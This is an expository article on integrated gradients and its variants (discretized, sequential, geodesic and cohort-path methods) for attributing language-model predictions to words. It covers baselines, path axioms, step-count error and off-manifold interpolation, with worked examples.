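# Discretized and sequential integrated gradients for word embeddings

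## How integrated gradients scores the words of a sentence

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single prediction of a neural network by giving each part of the input a number, called its attribution, that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced IG for neural networks in general, and researchers still use it on language models, where the parts of the input are words. IG starts from an uninformative input, moves in a straight line to the real one, and adds up the network's gradients along the way.

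Two later methods add up gradients as IG does, but along different routes. Discretized integrated gradients (DIG), introduced in Sanyal and Ren's *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), bends the route so that it passes near real words. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG), introduced in Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023), moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

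### From a sentence to a single number

A language model splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. Each token gets its own score, so "word" will mean token from here on. A sentence of $n$ words with $D$-dimensional embeddings enters the model as an $n \times D$ table of numbers. In normal use, every row of this table is the embedding of a word in the model's vocabulary, but the network can compute an output from any vectors, and IG depends on this.

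IG also needs one output number, $F(x)$. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, $F$ can be the probability of the predicted class, or its logit (the raw score before the conversion to a probability). It can also be the difference between the logits of two answers, as in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), where two Phi-3 language models labeled prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The choice matters because a probability flattens out near 1, where a logit may keep rising. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the model and its scalar output first in a ten-item checklist of what an attribution study should report.

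### Why one gradient is not enough

The gradient of $F$ gives the rate at which the output changes when any one of the $n \times D$ numbers changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, multiplying a feature's gradient by its input value gives exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a network, the same product is unreliable where the output has levelled off, because the gradient there is near zero even for features that contributed to the output.

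Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. If the uninformative input is 0 and the real input is 2, the output rises by 1 entirely because of $x$, yet the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so an attribution based on that gradient is zero too. Classifiers often behave like this. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) describes how a well-trained classifier's output plateaus, and its gradients become negligible, once it is confident. If a review contains three glowing adjectives, the classifier may be so confident that none of the three has a noticeable gradient.

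IG therefore collects gradients all the way up the slope. Write $x$ for the real input, $x'$ for the uninformative input or baseline, and $i$ for one of the coordinates:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside $F$ moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that coordinate $i$ moves. In the ReLU example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

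For a large network nobody can work out the integral exactly, so practitioners replace it with a Riemann sum over $m$ evenly spaced interpolation points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

Running the network forwards and backwards once gives the gradients for every coordinate of every word, so scoring a sentence of any length takes $m$ runs.

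This leaves $D$ attributions per word, one for each embedding dimension. A single dimension means little to a reader, so the word's score is the sum $s_w = \sum_{j=1}^{D} \mathrm{IG}_{w,j}(x)$, where $w$ is the word and $j$ the dimension. The sum keeps the sign of each attribution. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, sums the attributions this way and takes absolute values only afterward. A positive score means that the word's move from baseline to real value raised the output, on balance, along this particular line. The score is the dot product of the word's displacement from the baseline and its average gradient along the line, so a word whose embedding lies close to the baseline will usually have a score near zero.

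### The baseline, and a sentence at 30% of the way

Sundararajan and colleagues used the all-zero vector as the baseline for text. For language models, the common alternatives are the embeddings of the padding token and the mask token, and the choice can change word scores considerably. The padding token fills up short sentences so that all sentences in a batch have equal length. The mask token replaces words hidden during the training of models such as BERT, which learn to predict them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for the mask token because training has taught the model that it represents missing information, whereas models that only predict the next word never learn to treat zeros or padding that way.

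Now take the sentence "the movie was good", which Sanyal and Ren use as their illustration, and stop at $\alpha = 0.3$. Every word is now 30% itself and 70% baseline. With invented two-dimensional embeddings and a baseline of (0.2, 0.4), the arithmetic looks like this:

| Word | Real embedding | What the model receives at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.29, 0.31) |
| movie | (1.2, −0.6) | (0.50, 0.10) |
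| was | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.26, 0.37) |
| good | (−0.8, 1.4) | (−0.10, 0.70) |

The model receives all four blended vectors at once. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that IG in general interpolates all inputs simultaneously. The gradient for "good" at this point therefore measures how the output responds to a small change in "good" while "movie" is also mostly baseline. No real sentence gives the model such vectors, and this objection motivates both DIG and SIG.

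Researchers sometimes leave a few positions unchanged in the baseline. For a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. The baseline in *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the template around the user's text.

### Other routes to the same sentence

Nothing in the idea of adding up gradients requires a straight line. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any continuous, piecewise smooth route with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The path method for $\gamma$ gives coordinate $i$ the attribution

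$$A^{\gamma}_i(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

This is coordinate $i$'s share of the line integral of the gradient. At each point on the path, the integrand is the partial derivative with respect to coordinate $i$ times that coordinate's rate of change. On the straight line, this rate is constant at $x_i - x'_i$, so the expression reduces to the IG formula.

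The choice of path affects the attributions even when there are only two features. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, use $F = x_1 x_2$, a function that is positive only when both features are present, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The attribution of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the attribution of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line splits the unit square in half, so each feature gets ½. Along the parabola $x_2 = x_1^2$, $x_1$ gets ⅓ and $x_2$ gets ⅔, which also add up to 1.

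### Which properties hold for every path

Sundararajan and colleagues defended IG by listing properties that an attribution method should have. They found no empirical test that could distinguish a faulty attribution from a faulty model or from artifacts of perturbing the data.

Every path method satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. By the chain rule, $F$ changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\gamma_i'(t)$. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals the total change in $F$. ReLU networks have kinks, where no gradient exists. Lerma and Lucas proved that completeness still holds if $F$ is Lipschitz continuous (there is a limit on how steep it can get) and has a gradient at almost every point of the path. The second condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ when the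 path runs along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, because every point there is a kink. Salek and Enguehard point out that completeness fixes only the signed sum, so a large positive score on one feature can offset a large negative score on another.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive equal attributions. Path methods use only the function's gradients, so they have this property if the path depends only on the input and the baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that the property fails for paths that depend on how the network is parametrized.

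Sensitivity has two requirements. First, a feature that the function ignores must get zero attribution, which holds on every path because the gradient for that feature is always zero. Second, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. The 2017 paper derived the second requirement from completeness for path methods in general. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the derivation needs a monotone path, on which no coordinate reverses direction. A coordinate with equal start and end values cannot move on such a path, so the whole change in output is attributed to the feature that differs. On other paths, that coordinate can leave its value and return to it, and receive attribution along the way.

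Symmetry requires two features to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes $F$ and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. The straight line satisfies this requirement, but the parabola above violates it by giving attributions of ⅓ and ⅔.

### What singles out the straight line

Lerma and Lucas pointed out that IG is not the only path method that preserves symmetry, contrary to a claim by Sundararajan and colleagues. Symmetry constrains only pairs of features whose values match each other at both the baseline and the input. A method that uses a straight path in those cases and a curved path in others also satisfies the definition, although Lerma and Lucas saw no reason to prefer such a method.

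Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the claim by adding affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature is converted to other units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. We can choose units for each coordinate so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Scale invariance means that the path in the new units is the original path, converted. Since all coordinates now start at the same value and end at the same value, symmetry requires them to stay equal along the whole path, so the path must be the diagonal. The diagonal is still a straight line when converted back to the old units, so IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance.

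Averaging over several paths can give different scores from IG, which follows one straight line. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG attributes the whole change in the function's value to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the line. The Shapley-Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching features one at a time, gives ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, admit that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

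It is debatable how much these theorems matter for text. Their features are single embedding coordinates, and the properties compare how a rule treats those coordinates across all possible functions. The properties don't depend on whether a trained model has ever received inputs like those on the line.

### Delta, the check on the number of steps

Completeness holds exactly for the integral and only roughly for the sum that a computer evaluates. The gap is Delta:

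$$\Delta = \sum_{w,j} \mathrm{IG}_{w,j}(x) - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)$$

In the ReLU example, 10 steps give an attribution of 0.8 (counting the slope at the kink as zero), so Delta is −0.2. With 100 steps, Delta is −0.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advised users to check the sum and add steps if it is off. On a BERT model for film-review sentiment, Enguehard measured a Delta of 0.304 for IG at 50 steps and 0.055 at 250.

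Sanyal and Ren set a 5% threshold for the average error, which can hide bad cases. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the error for each sentence as a fraction of the total. With the large version of BERT on news classification, more than 60 of 100 texts came within 5% by 100 steps, and 98 did so at some point within 1,000. A few still had errors above 700% at 5,000 steps, though a small difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$ would inflate such percentages. The error did not always fall as the steps increased. The gradient is close to zero along most of the line and large in a narrow stretch, which an evenly spaced grid can miss. Makino and colleagues recommend raising the number of steps for each text until the error is small. Practice is less strict. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*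 used 50 steps throughout, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* used 8.

Delta does not help choose between paths. The word scores should add up to the same total for every path between the same baseline and input, so a straight path and a bent one can both have a Delta of zero while dividing that total differently among the words.

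## What can be wrong with the points between a word and the baseline

Sanyal and Ren call the points on the straight path out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Other papers call such points off-manifold. Both terms cover three separate problems, and a path that fixes one can still have the others. A blended embedding may be far from every real word. The embeddings together may not form a plausible sentence, even if each one is close to a word. Or the path may cross a region where the model's output changes steeply for reasons that have little to do with the sentence.

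### Embeddings far from every real word

To measure how far a path strays from the vocabulary, Sanyal and Ren introduced the word-approximation error (WAE):

$$\mathrm{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\,\min_{v \in V}\,\mathrm{dist}(w^k, v)$$

Here $w^k$ is the $k$-th of $m$ interpolation points for the word $w$, and $V$ is the set of word embeddings in the model's vocabulary. WAE is the average distance from an interpolation point to the nearest real word. The WAE of a sentence is the average over its words.

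In the invented example above, "good" has embedding (−0.8, 1.4) and the baseline is (0.2, 0.4). The midpoint of the line between them, (−0.3, 0.9), is 0.71 from each end, and the next nearest word, "was", is 0.92 away. If the baseline is itself the embedding of a token, such as padding, both ends of the line are tokens, so the token nearest to any point on the line is no farther away than the nearer end. With many evenly spaced points, WAE is therefore at most a quarter of the distance between the word and the baseline, or 0.35 for "good".

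On SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, Sanyal and Ren measured an average WAE for IG of 0.302 with BERT, 0.344 with DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and 0.669 with RoBERTa (a BERT variant trained differently). WAE is in the units of each model's own embeddings, and one model's embeddings may be more spread out than another's, so the higher figure for RoBERTa doesn't show that its path is worse. It would help to compare WAE with the distance between a real word and its nearest neighbor in the vocabulary. If that distance is typically 1.0, a point 0.3 away from a word is still close to it.

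The term "off-manifold" also implies more structure than a vocabulary has, since a vocabulary is a finite set of separate points. A manifold is a smooth surface that looks flat at close range, and the manifold hypothesis is that real data lie on or near such a surface inside a much larger space. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens in several language models, including Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, around which a statistical test rejects the hypothesis. For a single word, "off-manifold" can only mean "far from the nearest word", which is what WAE measures.

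### Real words that form no sentence

Even if every interpolation point coincided with a real word, making WAE zero, the words might not make sense together. Halfway along the path, "the movie was good" might become "of actor were nice". DIG chooses an anchor word for each position separately, so nothing prevents such combinations. Sanyal and Ren say that the choice of points should also take into account the meaning of the altered sentence, and that their method does not strongly enforce this.

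The most detailed case against adjusting each position separately comes from genetics. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, study a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and 1,654 genetic variants. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up a learned embedding for that number, so a genotype is like a sentence with 1,654 positions and three possible words at each. Moving each position separately to a valid value, as DIG does, can produce a genotype that no person in the data has.

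Niwarthana and colleagues build their path from people instead. They link each person in the training data to the five others whose genotypes differ from that person's at the fewest variants. They then look for the shortest chain from a healthy person, who serves as the baseline, to the patient whose prediction they want to explain. The path runs through embedding space in straight segments from one person in the chain to the next. Since the segments join end to end, the attributions still add up to the total change in output. To get the final scores, they average over several such paths from different healthy people.

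They first checked that the network uses combinations of variants. A version that could only add up separate effects distinguished patients from controls less well, with an area under the curve of 0.681 against the network's 0.732, where 0.5 is chance. They then compared the cohort path with the straight line, which passed through much less probable genotypes. The negative log-likelihood accumulated along the straight line was 41.7, against 12.3 along the cohort path. Gradients on the straight line were also larger on average (2.81 against 1.12) and varied more from step to step (a variance of 0.87 against 0.09). The two paths ranked the variants quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

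To test the rankings, Niwarthana and colleagues removed the top-ranked variants step by step and measured the area under the prediction curve. A smaller area means the prediction fell sooner. Removing variants can create genotypes that nobody has, so they also ran a version that replaces each altered genotype with the nearest observed one. They acknowledge that this version favors their method. They also tested the rankings on simulated patients with 30 known causal variants, using the area under the precision-recall curve as the score, where chance is 0.018.

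| Method | Deletion area, variants reset singly (lower is better) | Deletion area, nearest observed genotype (lower is better) | Recovery, interacting effects (higher is better) | Recovery, additive effects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| DIG | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Changing one variant at a time | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| KernelSHAP with observed genotypes | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
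| Cohort path | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

The recovery figures are for 2,000 simulated people. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Here it fills in missing variants from real people.

Using valid values at each position helped, since DIG did better than IG, and using valid combinations helped further. The path made almost no difference when the simulated effects were purely additive, as expected if the problem is in the combinations. But on the real patients, the cohort path barely beat the leave-one-out score in the third row, which needs no path. The real test set was small, at a tenth of 217 people. With 200 simulated people, recovery under interacting effects fell to 0.19 for the cohort path and 0.11 for IG. Niwarthana and colleagues advise against reading the rankings as evidence about individual variants.

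To stop a variant from receiving credit when baseline and patient share the same value, the method requires every person along the chain to match both wherever they agree. Patient and baseline differ at 612 variants on average, so an intermediate person would have to match at all of the remaining 1,042 or so, which seems very demanding for a cohort of this size. If no such chain exists, the method falls back on the straight line. Niwarthana and colleagues report an average of 4.1 segments per path but not how often the method falls back, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain on real patients comes from the route and how much from averaging over baselines. Their ablation suggests that more of it comes from the route. Under the version of the test that favors their method, dropping the requirement that genotypes be observed raised the deletion area from 0.35 to 0.42, while using a single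 path raised it only to 0.37.

### Learned surfaces and observed cases

A path can also stay close to real data by following a surface that a second network has learned. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) does this for images. It trains a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which one compresses images into short codes and the other expands codes into images. Expanding the codes along a route through the code space gives a series of realistic images. The method uses the geodesic, the shortest route on a curved surface, which here is the route along which the expanded images change least in total. Adding up the classifier's gradients along the images on this route gives the attributions.

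On photographs of pets, this lowered infidelity from 7.65 for IG to 1.86. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict for an altered image and the actual change. The attributions were also harder to manipulate. However, Zaher and colleagues trained the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so their path runs through the kind of image that the classifier saw in training. An existing classifier would not have been trained on those reconstructions. Zaher and colleagues also had to add plain black and white images to the VAE's training data, because otherwise it could not reproduce the usual baselines.

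Baselines for text have the same problem. A sentence made up entirely of padding or mask tokens is not an ordinary sentence, so any path from it begins off-manifold, whatever the path's shape.

Paths through observed data points need no generative model. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* (Jha, Aicher and colleagues, 2020) applied an early alternative to the straight path to RNA splicing and handwritten digits. One version finds a shortest path through neighboring data points. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Simpson, Millar and colleagues, 2025) steps from node to node in a graph and computes gradients only at actual nodes, so it uses no interpolated points. But a path with three edges then gives a sum of only three large steps, which may be far from the total change in output.

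Taking the points from a generative model and taking them from observed cases lead to different kinds of error. A generative model can supply a point anywhere on the path, but the point is only as realistic as the model. Observed cases are real, but the path still has to cross the gaps between them, which are wide if data are sparse. The gaps are very wide in text, because two reviews of 20 words rarely have the same word at the same position. A dataset will therefore seldom contain a chain of real sentences that leads from one review to the other by changing a few words at a time. Sanyal and Ren also considered learned paths for text but left them for later work, because modeling such a complex space seemed a considerable challenge. The points in DIG are meant to be realistic only at the level of single words, and SIG keeps all words but one at their real values.

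### Steep regions along the way

A point can closely resemble the model's training data and still have a huge gradient, for instance if it lies on the boundary between two classes. This problem comes from the shape of the model's output surface, so using realistic points doesn't fix it. It was raised early for images, where *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) changes only some of the pixels at each step, chosen so that the path avoids large gradients.

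Salek and Enguehard illustrate the problem with two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. They trained a small network to tell the upper crescent from the lower one. The network's output is almost flat within each class and steep at the boundary. Two points deep inside the same class have nearly equal outputs, so they expect attributions of similar size for both. With the baseline at (−0.5, −0.5), IG violates this expectation for some points, giving the two coordinates large attributions of opposite sign. The straight lines from the baseline to these points lie mostly in the steep region.

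A function with two inputs shows how this happens. Let $f = \sigma(10(x_1 - x_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. From the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 0.8), the output rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The straight line stays close to the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, where $f$ is steepest, and IG assigns 1.90 to $x_1$ and −1.52 to $x_2$. Both exceed 1 in magnitude, although $f$ can never change by more than 1. If $x_1$ moves first and then $x_2$, the path quickly leaves the steep region, and the attributions are 0.50 and −0.12. Both pairs add up to 0.38, the total change in the output.

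Geodesic integrated gradients, the method that Salek and Enguehard propose, looks for a path that avoids steep ground. The geodesic in their case depends on the model they want to explain, whereas in manifold integrated gradients it depends on the data. They define the length of a path as

$$L(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \big|\nabla f(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\big|\, dt$$

where $\nabla f$ is the vector of all partial derivatives of $f$. (They write it in the notation of Riemannian geometry.) This length is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along the path.

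The definition does not quite achieve its purpose. The shortest possible length is $|f(x) - f(x')|$, and every path on which the output never reverses direction attains it. In the logistic example, the straight line is such a path, with length 0.38, while the detour has length 0.62 because the output overshoots and comes back. The straight line is therefore a geodesic under this definition, even though it gives the inflated attributions. The practical version instead samples points, links each to its nearest neighbors, and weights each link by the size of the gradient times the distance, regardless of direction. By that measure the straight line has length 3.45 and the detour 0.88, so a shortest-path search would select the detour.

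Salek and Enguehard justify the method with a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness:

$$\sum_i |A_i(x)| = |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Unlike ordinary completeness, the axiom does not let positive and negative attributions cancel. They state a theorem that a path satisfies the axiom if and only if it is a geodesic, but the theorem fails for $f = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradient is the same everywhere, so every path assigns 1 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$. The absolute values add to 1.5 but the output changes by only 0.5, so no path satisfies the axiom. The proof assumes that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient, but a path from (0, 0) that does so never reaches (1, 1).

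The axiom is probably not desirable for text anyway. If a review contains "brilliant" and "dull", the two words push the classifier in opposite directions, so their scores should have opposite signs. Cancellation alone is therefore no sign of a fault, though scores of 1.90 and −1.52 look suspicious because they are so large relative to a change of 0.38.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. On the crescents, Salek and Enguehard ranked points by their total absolute attribution and counted how many in the top half were outside the baseline's class. Summed over noise levels, the nearest-neighbor version scored 0.531, against 0.487 for IG and 0.299 for random attributions. The path of Jha and colleagues, which follows the data and ignores gradients, scored 0.470, and *Guided Integrated Gradients*, which was designed to avoid steep regions, scored 0.361. The test measures the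 same property that the axiom requires, so the nearest-neighbor version's higher score is not independent support.

For 100 photographs, masking the pixels that the geodesic method scored highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.27, averaged over different amounts of masking, compared with 0.21 for IG. These results have no confidence intervals. The geodesic method took about 14 minutes per image, compared with one second for IG. Salek and Enguehard did not test language models.

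### From unfamiliar points to wrong scores

It is easy to slide from "the model has never received such inputs" to "the word scores are wrong". The argument needs four premises:

1. The interpolation points lie far from the inputs in the training data.
2. The model's gradients at these points differ from its gradients near real sentences.
3. The difference carries enough weight in the integral to change the word scores.
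4. The changed scores are worse descriptions of what the model's predictions on real sentences depend on.

Distances can support the claim that the points are unfamiliar. WAE provides this support for single words, but whole sentences require an estimate of how probable a combination of embeddings is. Points on the straight path are almost certainly unfamiliar, because real sentences never contain blended embeddings.

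Whether gradients differ on and off the data depends on the model. A network may behave smoothly between its training points, in which case unfamiliarity does no harm. Finding out requires comparing the gradients directly, as Niwarthana and colleagues did for genotypes. For language models, *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that gradients near an all-zero baseline are large and dominate the integral.

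Large gradients may not affect the scores. Gradient errors perpendicular to a word's displacement don't contribute to the dot product, and errors at different points can cancel. Showing an effect on the scores requires computing them along two paths between the same baseline and input. The rank correlation of 0.41 in the genotype study suggests an effect, but the cohort method also averages over several baselines, which may explain part of the disagreement.

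The hardest premise to establish is that the scores get worse. Two paths that disagree can't both be the best description, but we can't tell from the disagreement which one to trust. Tests that delete words or variants also feed the model unfamiliar inputs. Simulated patients have known causes, but a trained network may rely on variants other than the true causes, and a path that stays close to the data could do well by reflecting the data more than the network. Ideally, the test would use a network whose rule is known in advance.

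In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) built 14 such networks by setting the weights by hand. Each one detects a particular group of atoms in a molecule, and none made an error on millions of real molecules. For 11 of the 14 networks, in the version that suits gradients better, IG ranked every atom of the group above every other atom in every molecule tested. For one of the other three, it failed to do this on about 15% of molecules.

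In another failure, a carbon atom outside the group received a higher attribution than some atoms inside it. Changing this atom from the zero baseline to its real value had no effect on the output when the rest of the molecule was at its real values. But on the straight path, all atoms are partly absent at once. At some of these in-between inputs, the network is near its threshold, and adding a little more of the irrelevant carbon raises the output. IG adds up these gradients, so the atom gets a positive attribution.

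Matuszek and colleagues then built two networks that give identical predictions on every valid molecule they tested but differ in between. IG explained one perfectly but spread the attributions of the other across neighboring atoms. This does not violate implementation invariance, because the two networks compute different functions on blended inputs. Both explanations could be acceptable to someone who wants to know how the network responds to arbitrary vectors, but not to someone who wants to know why it classified a real molecule as it did, since the two networks follow the same rule on real molecules. Matuszek and colleagues designed the second network to make IG fail, and they leave open how often trained networks behave this way.

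## Paths that pass near real words: discretized integrated gradients

DIG keeps the endpoints of IG's path but changes the points between them. For each word in a sentence, Sanyal and Ren's algorithm builds a separate chain of interpolation points from the word's embedding to the baseline, which is the padding token in their experiments. To find each point, it looks up a nearby real word, called the anchor word, and adjusts that word's embedding. The model then receives one point from every chain at once, so all the word embeddings still change together, as in IG.

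### Building a path from anchor words

The algorithm first finds, for every word in the vocabulary, the $K$ words with the nearest embeddings. These lists don't depend on the sentence, so the algorithm only has to compute them once per model. Sanyal and Ren used $K = 500$ in their main run on DistilBERT.

The search starts at the real word and works back toward the baseline in rounds. In each round, a step called AnchorSearch chooses a word from the current word's list. A step called Monotonize then changes the chosen embedding so that every coordinate lies between the current word and the baseline. Write $w$ for the current word, $w'$ for the baseline, $a$ for the chosen word and $m$ for the number of interpolation points. Coordinate $j$ of $a$ is monotonic if $a_j$ lies between $w'_j$ and $w_j$. Monotonize keeps the monotonic coordinates and replaces the rest:

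$$c_j = \begin{cases} a_j & \text{if } a_j \text{ lies between } w'_j \text{ and } w_j \\[4pt] w_j - \tfrac{1}{m}\,(w_j - w'_j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result $c$ is the new interpolation point. A replaced coordinate is the current word's coordinate moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, so its value does not depend on the anchor word.

Sanyal and Ren offer two rules for choosing the anchor. Greedy applies Monotonize to every word in the list and picks the word that moves least. MaxCount picks the word with the most monotonic coordinates.

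The two rules can give different results. Suppose a word has embedding (1, 1, 1), the baseline is (0, 0, 0), $m = 4$, and the list contains only two neighbors, A = (0.8, 0.9, 2.0) and B = (0.9, 1.05, 1.05). A replaced coordinate becomes $1 - \tfrac14 = 0.75$.

| Neighbor | Monotonic coordinates | After Monotonize | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (0.8, 0.9, 0.75) | 1.25 |
| B | 1 | (0.9, 0.75, 0.75) | 0.42 |

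Greedy picks B because Monotonize moves it by only 0.42. MaxCount picks A because A has two monotonic coordinates and B has one, even though A's third coordinate has to move a long way. MaxCount favors words with many monotonic coordinates because they need few changes, which should keep the point close to a real word. But one large change can move the point farther than two small ones, and Sanyal and Ren note that only Greedy keeps the point close to its anchor by design.

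Even so, MaxCount had the lower word-approximation error (WAE) in all nine combinations of model and dataset tested. The example suggests how this can happen. WAE measures the distance to the nearest word of any kind, which in the example is the original word, (1, 1, 1). The adjusted A is 0.34 away from it and the adjusted B is 0.37 away, so both are closer to the original word than to their anchors. A low WAE may therefore mean only that the path has not yet gone far from the original word.

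This is probably common in real embeddings too. If a word's neighbors scatter evenly around it, about half of a typical neighbor's coordinates lie on the side away from the baseline, and Monotonize replaces them all. A typical candidate would then contribute about half of its coordinates to the interpolation point, though both rules favor candidates that contribute more.

### Adding up uneven steps

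In IG, all steps along the path have the same length, so the formula can put the total distance in front of the sum. The steps in DIG differ in length and direction, so each gradient needs its own step. For coordinate $i$ of the sentence,

$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m-1} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

where $x^1$ is the baseline and $x^m$ is the real sentence. The word score is again the sum over the word's coordinates. If the points are evenly spaced on a straight line, the formula gives ordinary IG, apart from which end of each step supplies the gradient.

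Sanyal and Ren let the sum run to $m$, which would require a point beyond the real sentence. Enguehard's open-source library of attribution methods, tint, sets the length of this extra step to zero. The library's version of DIG therefore gives weight to the gradient at the baseline but none to the gradient at the real sentence. The IG formula given earlier takes each gradient from the end of its step, so it includes the gradient at the real sentence and omits the one at the baseline.

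This would hardly matter with many short steps, but the step next to the baseline can be long. The search follows lists of neighbors, and no rule ensures that it gets near the baseline by the last round. The path covers the remaining distance in a single step, and the sum multiplies that step by the gradient at the baseline, a point that is itself off-manifold.

### Does the path have to be monotone?

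Sanyal and Ren require that each coordinate move only toward its input value along the path from the baseline. They call this essential because, in their account, the Riemann sum approximates the integral only on monotone paths. They also point out that without the requirement, every interpolation point could be a real word and WAE would be zero. Monotonize, whose only purpose is to enforce the requirement, is the step that moves the points off the vocabulary.

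The procedure may not meet the requirement. According to the paper, the anchor $a$ becomes the new $w$ in the next round. Unlike the adjusted point, the anchor can lie outside the range between the word and the baseline. Suppose that embeddings have one dimension, the input is 1, the baseline is 0 and $m = 4$. If the first anchor is 1.5, Monotonize replaces it with 0.75 because it lies outside the range from 0 to 1. In the next round the range runs from 0 to 1.5. If the second anchor is 1.2, it lies inside this range and Monotonize leaves it unchanged. The path then goes from 1 to 0.75 to 1.2, so it turns back and passes the input.

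This can happen with an ordinary anchor. In the example with three coordinates, Greedy picks B, whose second and third coordinates are 1.05. If Monotonize replaces the second coordinate again in the next round, the new value is $1.05 \times \tfrac34 = 0.79$, which is farther from the baseline than the previous round's 0.75.

The procedure would be monotone if each round used the anchor's list of neighbors but measured the range from the adjusted point $c$. In one dimension, the second range would then run from 0 to 0.75, and Monotonize would replace the anchor at 1.2 with 0.56. The paper gives some support for this reading by also describing the later rounds as using "the previous anchor and perturbed points". Its pseudocode doesn't settle the question, because it never updates the current word and, taken literally, would return the same point $m$ times.

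In the README for their code, Sanyal and Ren describe the later rounds as repetitions of the same step and call the result a zigzag path. That fits both readings, because a path can zigzag through space while each coordinate keeps moving in one direction. tint doesn't settle the question either, because its DIG function takes a finished path from the user and doesn't check whether the coordinates turn back. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) argue in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* that DIG's path can become so irregular that it violates the requirement, but they give no example of such a path.

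Enguehard replies that the requirement is unnecessary. A path method computes a line integral, and the matching sum (a Riemann–Stieltjes sum) multiplies each gradient by the signed change in the coordinate:

$$\sum_{i} f(g(c_i))\,\big[g(t_{i+1}) - g(t_i)\big], \qquad c_i \in [t_i, t_{i+1}]$$

Here $g$ is the path, $f$ is the gradient and the $t_i$ are moments along the path. The $t_i$ must be in order, but $g$ can move back and forth. If a coordinate moves back, its step is negative, and the sum subtracts what it added when the coordinate moved forward. DIG's formula already has this form.

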